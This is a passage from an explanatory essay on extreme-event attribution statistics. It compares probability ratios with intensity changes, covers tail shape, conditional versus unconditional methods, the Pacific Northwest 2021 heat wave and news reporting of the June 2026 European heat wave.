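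With σ still 1°C but a shape of −0.2, the upper limit is 5°C above the location. The same one-in-100-year heat wave lies 3.01°C above the location, so d is 1.99°C. A shift of 1°C leaves 0.99°C between the event and the counterfactual limit. The ratio of these distances is about 2, and PR is about the fifth power of that ratio, or 32, compared with 2.7 for zero shape. A shift of 2°C puts the event less than a hundredth of a degree above the counterfactual limit and makes PR infinite. A shift of 1.9°C would make PR about 4.6 million, although ΔI hardly differs between these two cases.

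The next table shows how PR depends on rarity. In every cell σ is 1°C and warming has shifted the distribution by 1°C, so ΔI is always 1°C.

| Return period today | PR, shape −0.2 | PR, shape 0 | PR, shape +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 years | 32 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | about 2,800 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

In 2018, the highest daily mean temperature at De Bilt in the Netherlands broke the previous record by 1.6°C. Philip and colleagues report that the fit gives this temperature a return period of very roughly 300 years in the present climate. The temperature is far above the fit's upper limit for 1900, so the PR is formally infinite. They prefer not to quote an infinite value because it depends on several assumptions.

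The shape is usually the least reliable of these. In the example above, the 2°C shift gives an infinite PR with a shape of −0.2 but a PR of only 45 with a shape of −0.1, and a century of yearly maxima is usually too short to tell the two shapes apart. An infinite PR therefore shows that the event is beyond the limit of the fitted curve, but not that the old climate could not have produced it.

PR can also grow with the threshold when there is no upper limit, as long as the tail thins out faster than a zero-shape tail, as a normal distribution's does. *Attributing extreme-event probability to a source variable* (2026) studies how much dry soil raised the chance of extreme heat in 2003 and 2010, and finds that the ratio rises with the threshold. Shifting a normal distribution by the average warming reproduces all of the ratios, so they are not evidence of an extra mechanism that strengthens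 the effect of dry soil on more extreme heat. The paper recommends reporting the shift and the spread, from which a reader can calculate the ratio at any threshold.

The ratio can also depend on whether the event is defined as a yearly maximum at least as hot as the observed one or almost exactly as hot. *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024) shows that the two definitions give the same ratio for very extreme events if the shape is zero or positive. They give different ratios if the shape is negative, which means the tail has an upper limit. In the example with a shape of −0.2 and a shift of 1°C, the ratio is 32 for heat at least as extreme as observed and about 16 for heat of exactly that magnitude.

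### A rainfall example

Suppose that the wettest day of the year has a location of 100 mm, a scale of 25 mm and zero shape in today's climate, and that warming has made all return levels 10% higher than they would have been. The one-in-100-year rainfall is now

100 + 4.6 × 25 = 215 mm.

In the counterfactual climate, the location is 90.9 mm, the scale is 22.7 mm and the one-in-100-year rainfall is 195.5 mm. ΔI is therefore 19.5 mm, or 10%. A fall of 215 mm is 5.46 scales above the location in this climate, so its yearly chance is 0.42%. PR is 1% divided by 0.42%, or about 2.4. The 10% increase in rainfall and the 2.4-fold increase in probability describe the same change.

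The formula PR ≈ exp(ΔI/σ) still works here if σ is the counterfactual scale (19.5/22.7 = 0.86, and exp(0.86) = 2.4). But ΔI in millimetres now grows with the size of the event, so PR grows too, from 1.8 for a one-in-10-year rainfall to 3.0 for a one-in-1,000-year rainfall. Otto, Barnes and colleagues (2024) write in *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution* that the rainfall of Hurricane Harvey follows a Gumbel distribution, so its PR does not depend on the magnitude. This is right for a shifted distribution but only roughly right for a scaled one, where PR still depends on magnitude, though far less than it does for heat with an upper limit.

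Real rainfall often has a heavier tail, which lowers PR. For the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016, Philip and colleagues cite a return period of about 500 years, a 17% increase in intensity and a PR of 2.8. Scaling the distribution in the example above by 17% would give a one-in-500-year fall a PR of about 5.7. The difference probably comes mostly from the shape of the distribution.

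In *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution*, Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026) use a distribution that resembles the four-day rainfall of Storm Boris, which flooded parts of central Europe in September 2024. Its shape parameter is 0.1, and 1.3°C of global warming raises its return levels by 14%. For rainfall at least as heavy as the storm's, PR is about 2.6. It rises slowly at higher thresholds but cannot exceed 1.14^(1/0.1), or about 3.7. PR levels off in this way when warming scales a heavy-tailed distribution. If warming shifts the distribution instead, PR falls towards 1 as the threshold rises.

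### Averaging over a large area

The same heat wave can have a much larger PR for a whole country than for one of its cities. When one place is unusually hot, another is often closer to normal, so the average temperature over a large area varies less from year to year than the temperature at a single station, which makes σ smaller. Averaging does not reduce the warming in the same way, because if every place has warmed by 1°C, the average has also warmed by 1°C.

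Suppose that averaging halves σ from 1°C to 0.5°C. With a shape parameter of zero and a shift of 1°C, PR rises from about 2.7 to about 7.4, while ΔI stays at 1°C. With the same shift and a shape parameter of −0.2, PR for a one-in-100-year event rises from 32 to infinity. In practice, ΔI changes somewhat because some places warm faster than others, but averaging does not systematically increase it as it does PR.

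*Importance of Framing for Extreme Event Attribution* finds this pattern in large sets of climate simulations, where attribution is generally stronger for larger areas and longer events. The IPCC's *Cross-Chapter Box Atlas.1, Figure 2* shows a similar effect for rain. It maps how much global warming is needed in a simulated climate before one-in-20-year daily rainfall becomes clearly more likely. Averaging over 25 grid boxes lowers the warming needed because it reduces natural variability.

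It would therefore be easy to get a high PR by choosing a large enough area. Philip and colleagues advise choosing the area that matches the harm. Heat affects people's health where they are, so a single station is appropriate for studying deaths in a city, while a national average is appropriate for studying the electricity supply. PRs for areas of different sizes are not comparable, even if the amount of warming is the same.

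Averaging over many places also requires an assumption about how often extremes coincide. In *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution*, Li and Castro-Camilo (2025) define an event as a weighted sum of the rainfall at several sites passing a threshold. Its probability depends on the tail of the rainfall distribution at each site and on whether a very wet day at one site tends to be very wet at the others. They compare three statistical models of this dependence. One assumes that the tendency persists however extreme the rain gets, another lets it weaken as the rain gets more extreme, and the third allows either.

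In their simulations, modeling the dependence between sites correctly mattered more than modeling the distribution at each site correctly. They then applied the models to simulated rainfall over Europe and the United States. The model with persistent dependence tended to inflate attribution values and matched the data less well than the other two. A wrong assumption about the tail can distort PR by biasing p₁ and p₀ by different factors, and a model can have this problem even if it fits very well at every station.

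### How much a short record can tell

ΔI is usually much more certain than PR. In a shift fit, ΔI depends on α, which researchers estimate from every year in the record, including the mild ones. PR also depends on σ, ξ and the exact threshold, and it magnifies errors in all of them.

Suppose a record is consistent with any shift between 0.5°C and 1.5°C, and σ is 1°C. For a one-in-100-year event, PR is then between 1.6 and 4.5 if the shape is zero, and between 4.2 and about 1,100 if the shape is −0.2. These ranges don't include uncertainty in the shape, which is the hardest parameter to estimate.

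Short records also tend to make rare events seem rarer than they are. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer found that maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, tends to underestimate ξ when the series is short. The fitted tail is then too thin, and its upper limit, if it has one, is often too low. A Bayesian fit, which combines the data with prior expectations about the parameters, removes part of the bias.

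*The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature* (Zeder, 2023) discusses an extreme case, the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, which broke all previous records. Fits to the data up to 2020 suggested that such temperatures were impossible even in the present climate. If p₁ and p₀ are both zero, PR is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but the same fit still gives a ΔI.

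However, part of ΔI's advantage comes from the shift assumption. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* warns that estimates of return levels can be very poor if the series is no longer than the return period. In a shift fit, the factual and counterfactual return levels share the same σ and ξ, so their errors cancel in the subtraction. If warming also changes σ, the errors don't fully cancel, and ΔI for a very rare event becomes much less certain than the fit suggests. The Siberian example also shows that a single year can change α.

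Even when the estimate of PR is infinite, its lower bound is often finite and still useful. Suppose an event occurs in 40 of 400 factual runs and in none of 400 counterfactual runs. The estimate of PR is infinite, but finding no events in 400 runs is compatible with a true chance of up to about 0.75%. PR is then at least about 13, ignoring the uncertainty in the factual count. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (Paciorek, Stone and Wehner, 2018) recommends methods that handle this case. These methods use the logarithm of PR, which puts a doubling and a halving equally far from no change.

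The bootstrap fails here because many of the resampled PRs are also infinite. In *Quantile-based Bias Correction and Uncertainty Quantification of Extreme Event Attribution Statements*, Jeon, Paciorek and Wehner (2016) instead take the smallest PR that is reasonably compatible with the data as a lower bound. For the hot summer of 2011 in the central United States, this bound barely depended on exactly how extreme or how rare they took the summer to be. The lower bound is therefore a far better summary than the best estimate for an event near an upper limit.

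### Adding climate models

A fit to observations shows that extremes have changed along with global temperature, but other factors may have changed over the same period. In India, for example, air pollution and irrigation have limited how much the hottest afternoons have warmed. Climate models let researchers change only greenhouse gases, so Philip and colleagues repeat the analysis with as many models as they can.

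They first check whether each model can produce such extremes realistically. Its scale and shape parameters must agree with the observed ones within the uncertainty. For rain, the shape parameter and the ratio of scale to location must agree instead. If fewer than two models pass, they do not regard the attribution as robust. For the European heat wave of 2017, for example, temperatures averaged over part of the Balkans varied too much in the models, which prevented a formal attribution there. Some models still passed for single stations, partly because the observed parameters are less certain at a station, which makes the test easier to pass.

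Models that pass may still be too hot or too wet overall. The simplest remedy is to define the event in the model by its observed return period instead of its magnitude. In the Brahmaputra basin, rain averaging 14.2 mm a day over ten days had a return period of about 11 years in the observations. In one model, the 11-year return level was 16.9 mm a day, so the researchers used that as the model's event threshold. The factual probability is then the same in the model as in the observations, and the model is used only to estimate the counterfactual probability.

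Each data set and each model now has its own PR and ΔI, and Otto, Barnes and colleagues describe how World Weather Attribution combines them. The group first averages the results from the observational data sets. These mostly record the same weather, so using several does little to reduce the uncertainty due to natural variability. Next, the group averages the model results, giving more weight to the more precise ones and adding an allowance if the models differ by more than chance would explain. Finally, it combines the two averages, again weighting by precision. It does this separately for ΔI and for the logarithm of PR.

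For the final step, suppose that the standard error of log PR is 0.8 for the observations and 0.4 for the models. The weights are proportional to 1/0.8² and 1/0.4², so the models get 80% of the weight. This is sometimes too much, because the models may share an error that doesn't show in their spread. Otto, Barnes and colleagues therefore also calculate an average that weights the observations and the models equally, and use judgement to choose between the two averages. If the observations and the models clearly contradict each other, the researchers don't combine them.

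Infinite PRs can't be averaged with finite ones, so they have to be replaced with finite values, a step ΔI doesn't require. World Weather Attribution used to replace them with 10,000. Otto, Barnes and colleagues now propose a replacement based on the finite part of each model's uncertainty range. For a 2023 heat wave in Madagascar, the old rule gives a PR of 4,920, with a range of 860 to 30,000, and the new one gives 3,660, with a range of 906 to 199,000. The lower bounds are similar, but the upper bounds mostly reflect the replacement rule.

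Haufs and colleagues found further problems when they tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true PR. In 39.2% of their 1,000 runs, the upper bound from the observations was infinite, which left the observations with practically no weight in the final result. The method's 95% intervals contained the true value in every run, rather than in about 95% of them, because they were far too wide. The top of a typical interval was about 22 times the bottom, partly because the intervals do not shrink as they should when more models agree.

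They suggest corrections to the method, and also an alternative in which the locations, scales, shapes and trends are combined first and PR is calculated only at the end. With their more careful version of this alternative, the top of the interval was about 2.3 times the bottom, and the intervals contained the true value 94.3% of the time. They acknowledge that the test somewhat favours the alternative, because they generated the data from the same kind of distribution that it assumes. Another advantage of combining the parameters is that it produces a complete pair of curves, from which anyone can calculate PR at any threshold, or ΔI at any return period, without repeating the analysis.

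The original method showed no statistically significant change in the probability of rain like Storm Boris's. Applied to the same observations and the same ten climate models, the corrected version and the alternative both showed a significant increase.

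## Deciding whether to hold the weather pattern fixed

World Weather Attribution's figure of 1.6°C for the Australian heat wave of January 2026 comes from comparing equally rare heat waves in climates with and without the warming, rather than the same weather pattern in both. Both comparisons give an answer in degrees, and a newspaper would describe either as how much hotter climate change made the heat wave.

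Holding the weather pattern fixed gives a conditional ΔI, rather than the unconditional ΔI that comes from comparing equally rare events. Climate scientists call this the storyline approach because they trace one event through the chain of causes behind it.

It is easy to confuse this choice with the one between frequency and intensity, since storyline studies usually report intensity. But the choices are independent, so there are four possible questions:

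| | Any weather | Same weather pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How much more often does heat like this occur? | How much more often does this pattern bring heat like this? |
| Intensity | How much hotter is an equally rare heat wave? | How much hotter is the heat that this pattern brings? |

The two intensity questions have the same answer only if warming does not change the weather patterns. Suppose each extra day of blocking adds 0.1°C to a summer's average temperature, and warming has made summers 1.2°C hotter for any given number of blocked days. The conditional ΔI is then 1.2°C. The unconditional ΔI is 1.6°C if warming has also added four blocked days to every summer, and 0.8°C if it has removed four.

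### The case for holding it fixed

Scientists are confident that warming raises temperatures and sea level and adds moisture to the air. They know much less about how it changes the circulation, the winds and pressure systems that determine where the heat or rain goes. Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of climate extreme events*, point out that the expected changes in circulation are small compared with natural variability, and that a large change in one run of a climate model may not appear in another run of the same model.

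An unconditional study includes these poorly known changes in circulation, so its results for storms and floods are often inconclusive. It also starts by assuming that climate change had no effect, so readers can easily mistake "no effect found" for "no effect", a false negative. Trenberth and colleagues find this starting point odd, given how much scientists already know about warming. They suggest taking the circulation as given, without asking whether it has become more likely, and working out how the known changes in heat, moisture and sea level affected the event.

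Their main example is the flooding around Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013. An unconditional study concluded that climate change had probably made such extreme five-day rainfall less likely, and the local newspaper reported that climate change was "not to blame". Trenberth and colleagues accept that the weather pattern was rare and that climate change had no discernible role in setting it up. But the sea west of Mexico, which supplied much of the moisture, was more than 1°C warmer than normal, and the air over Denver held more water vapour than in any September since 1956. They think this would probably not have happened without climate change. They also argue that the study's model was too coarse to reproduce the event. Their argument makes a human contribution to the rainfall plausible, but it does not give a ΔI, because they did not simulate the same storm without the warming.

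Trenberth and colleagues come closer to giving a number for Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York in 2012. Forecasters reran the storm with the sea off the coast at its average temperature, 1 to 1.5°C cooler than it actually was. The track hardly changed, but the real, warmer sea produced 35% more rain and winds 3.6 metres per second stronger. These figures are the conditional intensity change due to all of the sea's extra warmth. Trenberth and colleagues attribute only a third to a half of that warmth to human-caused warming, so climate change accounts for only part of the 35%.

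Conditioning also removes noise. *A common framework for approaches to extreme event attribution* (Shepherd, 2016) explains that temperatures vary much less among days with the same weather pattern than among all days, so conditioning makes the factual and counterfactual distributions narrower and they overlap less. Shepherd's example is the cold European winter of 2010, which was warmer than its very unusual circulation would normally bring but seems to be evidence against warming if one ignores the circulation. He treats the two approaches as parts of one framework, in which the right amount of conditioning depends on the question and on what is uncertain.

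### What a fixed pattern leaves out

The most obvious objection is that a storyline study does not estimate how often the weather pattern occurs. Philip and colleagues give this as one reason World Weather Attribution's protocol uses the unconditional approach, since planners need to know how the frequency of extremes is changing.

Leaving out changes in circulation can change the conclusion. In 2013, parts of south-eastern Germany received a month's rain in three days. The extra moisture in warmer air would, on its own, have turned a one-in-200-year event into a one-in-120-year event. In simulations that also let the circulation change, the event's likelihood did not change, presumably because the circulation offset the effect of the moisture. In other cases the circulation adds to the effect of the warming, so holding the weather pattern fixed does not always exaggerate the role of climate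 change.

The second objection is about bias. A record heat wave needs nearly ideal conditions, with high pressure in the right place at the right time, clear skies and perhaps dry soil. Any change to these conditions, even one unrelated to warming, is likely to make the heat less extreme. A simulation that removes the warming may therefore be cooler partly because removing it disturbed these conditions.

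As a remedy, Philip and colleagues recommend simulating a warmer world as well. Suppose the heat wave reaches 40°C in the simulation of the present, 38.5°C in the cooler world and 41.5°C in the warmer one. The temperature changes by the same amount in both directions, which supports a ΔI of 1.5°C. But if the warmer world reaches only 39.5°C, both the cooling and the warming have disturbed the event. Half the difference between the warmer and cooler worlds is then 0.5°C, which is a better estimate of ΔI as long as the disturbance lowers the temperature by the same amount in each.

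Many studies fall between "conditional" and "unconditional". A model that uses the observed sea surface temperatures, for example, already holds part of the event's circumstances fixed. Stating exactly what a study holds fixed is therefore more useful than giving it either label.

Many attribution scientists reacted to the storyline proposal with hostility, which was sometimes personal. Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), in *Climate Change Attribution: When Is It Appropriate to Accept New Methods?*, argue that neither approach is right or wrong in an absolute sense. The choice depends partly on whether society is more worried about overestimating harm or underestimating it, which varies with the context. A city deciding whether to strengthen its flood defences may worry more about missing a real effect, while a court may worry more about blaming a defendant for an effect that didn't occur. However,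 this only helps to choose between methods that answer the question being asked. A city that needs to know how often it will flood can't learn this from a conditional ΔI, even if its main concern is to avoid underestimating the danger.

### The conditional probability ratio

Frequency attribution can be conditional too. Let E be the extreme event and C the conditions that the researchers hold fixed. In each world, the probability of E given C is the probability of both together divided by the probability of C. Dividing the factual result by the counterfactual one gives

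PR(E | C) = PR(E and C) / PR(C).

Suppose that without warming, 20% of summers have a strong block, and 10% of those summers reach the event threshold. The chance of a summer with both is 2%. With warming, only 16% of summers have a strong block, but 30% of those reach the threshold, so the chance of both is 4.8%. Then

PR(E and C) = 4.8% / 2% = 2.4,
PR(C) = 16% / 20% = 0.8,
PR(E | C) = 2.4 / 0.8 = 3.

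Blocked summers have become three times as likely to reach the threshold. If summers without a block never reach it, the unconditional PR is 2.4. If warming had halved the number of blocked summers, the conditional PR would still be 3, but the unconditional PR would be only 1.5.

*On the role of moderator and mediator variables in conditional event attribution* (Buschow, Friederichs and Hense, 2026) applies the identity to the central European summers of 2006 and 2007. Both were about 1.5°C warmer than the 1961–1990 average, but for different reasons. The summer of 2006 had about ten more days of blocking than usual, one of the highest totals on record. The summer of 2007 had a normal amount of blocking but followed a dry spring with unusually warm seas.

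The researchers used seven climate models to estimate how likely the summer temperatures of 2006 and 2007 were with and without human influence. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 10 for both summers without any conditions. When the researchers condition on each year's blocking, spring rainfall and spring sea temperature, the ratio is close to 1 for 2006 and about 100 for 2007.

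Blocking explains more than half of the natural variation in these summer temperatures, so fixing it makes both distributions much narrower. In 2007 the narrower distributions separate the two worlds more clearly, and the observed temperature fits the factual world far better. In 2006 there was so much blocking that a hot summer was to be expected even without climate change, and the observed temperature fits both worlds about equally well.

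The result for the summer of 2006 does not rule out an effect of warming, because Buschow and colleagues compare the chances of almost exactly the observed temperature, not of a temperature at least as high. The ratio of those chances shows whether the observation fits the warmer or the cooler world better, not how much the warming contributed. Suppose that two normal distributions with the same spread are two standard deviations apart, and that the observed temperature is halfway between them. That temperature is equally likely in both worlds, so the ratio is 1. But the chance of a summer at least that hot is 84% in the warmer world and 16% in the cooler one, which gives a PR of 5.3, and ΔI is two standard deviations.

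Their results also show why it matters which conditions are fixed. Climate change has hardly affected blocking in these models, but it has warmed the sea. Fixing the sea temperature at its observed value therefore excludes any warming that reached the summer through the sea, and it lowers the ratio in both years. A variable that carries part of an effect is called a mediator, and estimating the whole effect of climate change requires letting mediators vary.

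Selecting conditions statistically, as Buschow and colleagues do, also differs from intervening on them, because a warm spring sea may go with a hot summer without causing it. Fixing the sea temperature inside a weather model would test whether it affects the summer. If it has no effect, fixing it will not change the simulated summer, although selecting on it can change the statistical result a great deal.

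### The Pacific Northwest heat wave of 2021

At the end of June 2021, extreme heat struck the north-west of the United States and western Canada. According to *The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021*, many places beat their all-time records by more than 5°C, and Canada's national record rose by 4.6°C to 49.6°C. Two attribution studies of this heat wave used the same variable, the highest daily maximum temperature averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver.

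Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) carried out the unconditional study, *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*. The area reached 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C. A curve fitted to the years before 2021 has an upper limit of about 35.5°C, so they departed from their usual practice and included 2021 in the fit. This gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower bound of 100 years. They then combined the observations with 21 climate models.

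Leach, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts*, studied the 2021 heat wave with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts model, which had predicted it. They repeated the model's forecasts from 3, 7 and 11 days before the peak and its seasonal forecast from 1 May. For the counterfactual, they lowered carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and removed the estimated human influence from ocean temperature and sea ice. They also simulated a warmer future by making the opposite changes, which provides the check that the protocol recommends. Carbon Brief's *How weather forecasts can spark a new kind of extreme-event attribution* describes the first use of this method, on a European winter heat wave in 2019.

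A forecast's starting date determines how much of the weather it fixes. The forecast started three days ahead is close to a storyline, because the high pressure and the moist Pacific air that fed the heat were largely in place by then. The forecast from 1 May fixes little more than the slowly changing state of the ocean and land.

| | Philip and colleagues (2022) | Leach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
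| Held fixed | No particular weather pattern | The weather at the start of each forecast |
| ΔI | 2.0°C (95% range 1.2 to 2.8°C) | 1.3°C (66% range 0.7 to 1.6°C) |
| PR | At least 150 | 8 (66% range 2 to 50) |
| Tail of the distribution | Has an upper limit | Has no upper limit |

The two values of ΔI are compatible, since their ranges overlap even though the forecast study's range is the narrower kind. They may differ partly because Leach and colleagues' counterfactual did not remove human influence from the soil, or from the air at the start of the forecast. The air over land cools little in a few days, so they scaled their results up to match the full warming over land. This assumes that the local heat responds in proportion to that warming, which held across their forecasts but might not for another event.

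The PRs look much further apart, and conditioning does not seem to explain the difference. The least conditioned forecast, from 1 May, gives a PR of 5 and a ΔI of 1.2°C. Leach and colleagues found that PR tends to fall as the forecasts start earlier, so less conditioning moves their result further from 150.

Most of the gap in PR probably comes from the shape of the tail. In EC-Earth3, one of the climate models in the unconditional study, ΔI is 1.3°C, the same as the forecast study's best estimate, but PR is 320. The distributions in these climate models have an upper limit, and a one-in-1,000-year event lies close to it. For the forecast study, Leach and colleagues instead assumed an exponential tail, which has no limit. With a scale of 1.7°C, typical of the climate models, a ΔI of 1.3°C gives a one-in-1,000-year event a PR of about 110 if the shape parameter is −0.2 (a tail with a limit),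 but only about 2 if it is zero (an exponential tail). The forecast study's PR of 8 lies between these, probably because Leach and colleagues fitted the tail only to the hottest fifth of the runs, where the probability falls faster.

Leach and colleagues argue that their result is more reliable because their model could produce this heat wave, so they did not have to extrapolate from milder ones with different causes. This argument is strong for the 11-day forecast, whose hottest runs just reached the observed temperature. It is weaker for the forecast from 1 May, because none of its runs reached that temperature, so the PR of 5 still depends on extrapolating the tail. Leach and colleagues also used only one forecasting model.

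In the unconditional study, Philip and colleagues compared the pressure pattern of 28 June with those of earlier Junes and Julys. They found that the pattern was probably not exceptional, although the temperatures were. Holding only the pressure pattern fixed would therefore leave much of the heat unexplained. The forecasts also include the clear skies, the state of the soil, and the moist air that released heat as its water vapour condensed.

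For a planner, the disagreement about PR matters more than the 0.7°C difference between the two estimates of ΔI. The unconditional study's best estimate is that such heat will return every 5 to 10 years once global warming reaches 2°C, which could happen as early as the 2040s, although its lower bound is only a threefold increase in frequency from once in 1,000 years. Leach and colleagues estimate that the probability doubles every 20 years, with a range of 10 to 50 years, which would make such heat only about twice as likely by the early 2040s as it was in 2021.

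## Reporting the result so that it is understood

Planners can look up the ranges behind estimates like those for the Pacific Northwest, but most other people hear one or two numbers in a news report, often on the day a rapid analysis comes out. Those numbers can easily come from different comparisons.

This happened in June 2026, when western Europe had the most severe heat wave ever recorded over the area that World Weather Attribution studied. The group published *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves in just a few decades* (2026) on 26 June, before the heat had ended. The analysis examined the three hottest days and the three hottest nights, and compared them with 1976 and 2003, which many Europeans remember for their heat. Some of the previous records dated from 1976, and 2003 had the first major heat wave of this century.

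| Compared with | Days: likelihood | Days: intensity | Nights: likelihood | Nights: intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | About 10 times as likely | About 2°C hotter | More than 100 times as likely | About 1.3°C hotter |
| June 1976 | Virtually impossible then | About 3.5°C hotter | Virtually impossible then | About 2.4°C hotter |

Reuters reported the results the same day, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Europe's heatwave 'virtually impossible' without climate change, scientists say* (2026). Reuters wrote that the night-time temperatures had become 100 times more likely than two decades ago, and that a similar heat wave in June 1976 would have been about 3.5°C cooler. The first figure is for nights, relative to 2003, and the second is for days, relative to 1976. Anyone who puts the two together will wrongly conclude that 3.5°C of warming made the heat 100 times as likely,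 when the temperature change that corresponds to the 100-fold increase is 1.3°C.

The Associated Press's *Europe's extreme heat impossible without climate change, experts say* (2026) gives another figure. It reports that the heat is 200 times more likely than it would have been 20 years ago, without separating days from nights. World Weather Attribution's summary of its findings does not include that figure.

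Both news agencies also reported that the heat would have been impossible, or virtually impossible, without climate change, whereas World Weather Attribution's statement was about 1976. The inference is fair, because a climate without any human influence would have been cooler than that of 1976. But both agencies left out that the statement applies to June, which is not usually the hottest month in western Europe. World Weather Attribution makes a weaker claim about 1976 as a whole, calling such temperatures "highly unlikely".

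### Putting both numbers on one baseline

The simplest solution is to report one row of the table, and the 2003 row is the better choice because it has a number in every cell. Compared with 2003, June days this hot are about 10 times as likely, and equally rare June days are about 2°C hotter.

If a report gives the two measures on different baselines, one of them has to move. Intensity changes add up. Equally rare June days warmed by about 2°C between 2003 and 2026 and by about 3.5°C between 1976 and 2026, so they must have warmed by about 1.5°C between 1976 and 2003. Probability ratios multiply instead:

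PR (2026 against 1976) = PR (2026 against 2003) × PR (2003 against 1976).

This works only if someone has calculated both ratios on the right. When the chance in 1976 is close to zero, the last ratio is very large or infinite.

ΔI is also easy to extrapolate to a year that nobody has analysed, as long as the extremes warm in proportion to the global average. World Weather Attribution found that the hottest days in the region are warming about three times as fast as the global average, and the hottest nights about twice as fast. With 1.4°C of global warming so far, this suggests that the hottest days are about 4.2°C hotter than in a preindustrial climate and the hottest nights about 2.8°C hotter. These figures are rough because the ratios may have been different before the data begin.

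The probability ratio (PR) for one amount of warming can't be converted into the PR for another without the whole distribution. Suppose that 2°C of warming makes hot days 10 times as likely. If the tail's shape parameter is zero, 3.5°C makes them 10^(3.5/2), or about 56, times as likely. With a shape parameter of −0.2 the PR is about 180, and with a more negative one it may be infinite. A journalist who has only the tenfold figure for 2003 therefore can't work out the figure for 1976.

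Even within a single row of the table, intensity and frequency can rank days and nights in opposite orders. Since 2003, the days have warmed more than the nights, but the likelihood of the hottest nights has risen at least 10 times as much as that of the hottest days. This is probably because hot nights vary less from year to year, or because the nights of June 2026 were closer to the upper limit of their distribution. If the shape parameter is zero, a scale parameter for the nights about a third of that for the days would be enough to explain the difference. A headline that reports only one of the two measures leaves out the opposite ranking.

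Other figures in degrees were in circulation. In IntelliNews' *Europe's June heat wave is most severe ever recorded*, the climatologist Zeke Hausfather estimates that the heat wave would have been about 3.2°C cooler without climate change. In *Anthropogenic climate change amplified the June 2026 Western European heatwave*, Zanchi, Holmberg and colleagues (2026) used a conditional method. They looked for past weather patterns similar to the one that brought the heat, and found that such patterns were up to 2.5°C warmer in 1988–2025 than in 1950–1987. The 2.5°C applies to the places that warmed the most, while in Paris and London the difference was at most 1.5°C. It also leaves out part of the most recent warming, because the later period is centred on about 2007.

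| Figure for the June 2026 heat | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 2°C | Equally rare June days in 2026 and 2003 |
| About 3.5°C | Equally rare June days in 2026 and 1976 |
| Up to 2.5°C | Similar weather patterns in 1988–2025 and 1950–1987 |
| About 3.2°C | The heat wave with and without climate change |
| 5 to 12°C | The heat wave and the seasonal average |

The last row is the most likely to mislead, because it is the largest number in degrees and often appears in the same paragraph as the others. It is the anomaly, not an attribution result, and it includes everything that made the week unusual.

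### Does likelihood wording exaggerate?

Even with matching baselines, "10 times as likely" sounds much more dramatic than "2°C hotter". The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, wants reports to give the temperature difference first. Its *What It Means for Climate Change to Make Heatwaves Worse* objects that likelihood wording treats a heat wave as something that either occurs or doesn't, although temperature varies continuously. The calculation counts only heat at or above the observed temperature, so it excludes a heat wave one degree cooler. According to the institute, the likelihood wording gives readers the false impression that people caused the whole heat wave rather than the last degree or two.

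Instead of reporting how much more likely warming made an event, a report can give the temperature with and without the warming. Before Lincolnshire in England reached 40.3°C in July 2022, Britain's weather service had reported that climate change could have made 40°C days up to ten times more likely. The Breakthrough Institute used climate models to estimate that the same day would have reached 38.7°C in a preindustrial climate and would reach about 42.7°C in a world with 3°C of global warming.

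The institute makes the argument at greater length in *Effective Climate Communication on Extremes Should Not Sacrifice Clarity* (2022), about the heat wave in India and Pakistan that spring. The Guardian reported in its headline that the climate crisis had made the heat wave 30 times more likely. The analysis behind that figure also found that climate change had made it 1°C hotter, slightly less than the region's average warming. Readers may well take "30 times" to mean that the weather patterns behind heat waves now occur 30 times as often. Those patterns are about as common as before, but they now start from a higher temperature.

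The essay compares this to a basketball player whose new shoes add one inch to every jump, which raises the share of jumps that reach 28 inches from one in 100 to one in 10. It would be odd to advertise the shoes as making such jumps ten times as likely, since the player doesn't jump any more often. But the institute grants that the tenfold increase is what matters if the player needs 28 inches to dunk.

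Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, had defended frequency measures ten years earlier on RealClimate (2012), in response to critics who counted only the share of a heat wave's degrees that came from warming. He argued that "the impacts of a heat wave are very non-linear", so the last degree does more harm than the first. Suppose a heat wave is 7°C above average and warming supplied the seventh degree. If harm is proportional to the anomaly, that degree accounts for 1/7 of it, or 14%. If harm grows with the square of the anomaly, the share is

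(7² − 6²) / 7² = 13/49,

or about 26%. If harm grows with the cube, it is 37%. If all the harm begins at a threshold of 6.5°C, it is 100%. Schmidt concluded that measures of frequency are "much more useful for anyone who cares about what effects these extremes are having".

The meteorologist Cliff Mass objected in the comments that people understand degrees, while a small shift in temperature can produce a huge change in the percentage of places that pass an arbitrary threshold. He called this "a good way to scare people, but not a good way to communicate information". He cited the freezing of water and the survival of pine beetles as effects that depend on actual temperature. Schmidt replied that both involve thresholds, so how often those thresholds are crossed matters most.

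Schmidt is right about thresholds, but his other examples support frequency attribution less well than he suggests. The 26% and the 37% come from the one degree of warming and an assumed damage function, not from the PR. If harm rises steeply but smoothly, a reader needs the intensity change and the damage function, and "10 times as likely" can't replace them. Smiley and colleagues make a similar point about Hurricane Harvey, where the extra rain due to climate change caused a proportionally larger increase in the number of flooded properties. A modest change in intensity can therefore have large effects, which is a reason to report the degrees or millimetres and explain their consequences.

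A threshold also has to matter to somebody, and the temperature of the latest heat wave may not be one at which anything breaks. A railway whose tracks buckle above a known temperature would do better to ask for the probability ratio (PR) at that temperature.

Schmidt has a better argument for frequency when no threshold is known, which is that people and ecosystems are least adapted to what they rarely experience. He points out that 100°F (38°C) is cool for a summer day in Phoenix and almost unbelievable in Maine. Unlike the temperature alone, the return period reflects this difference.

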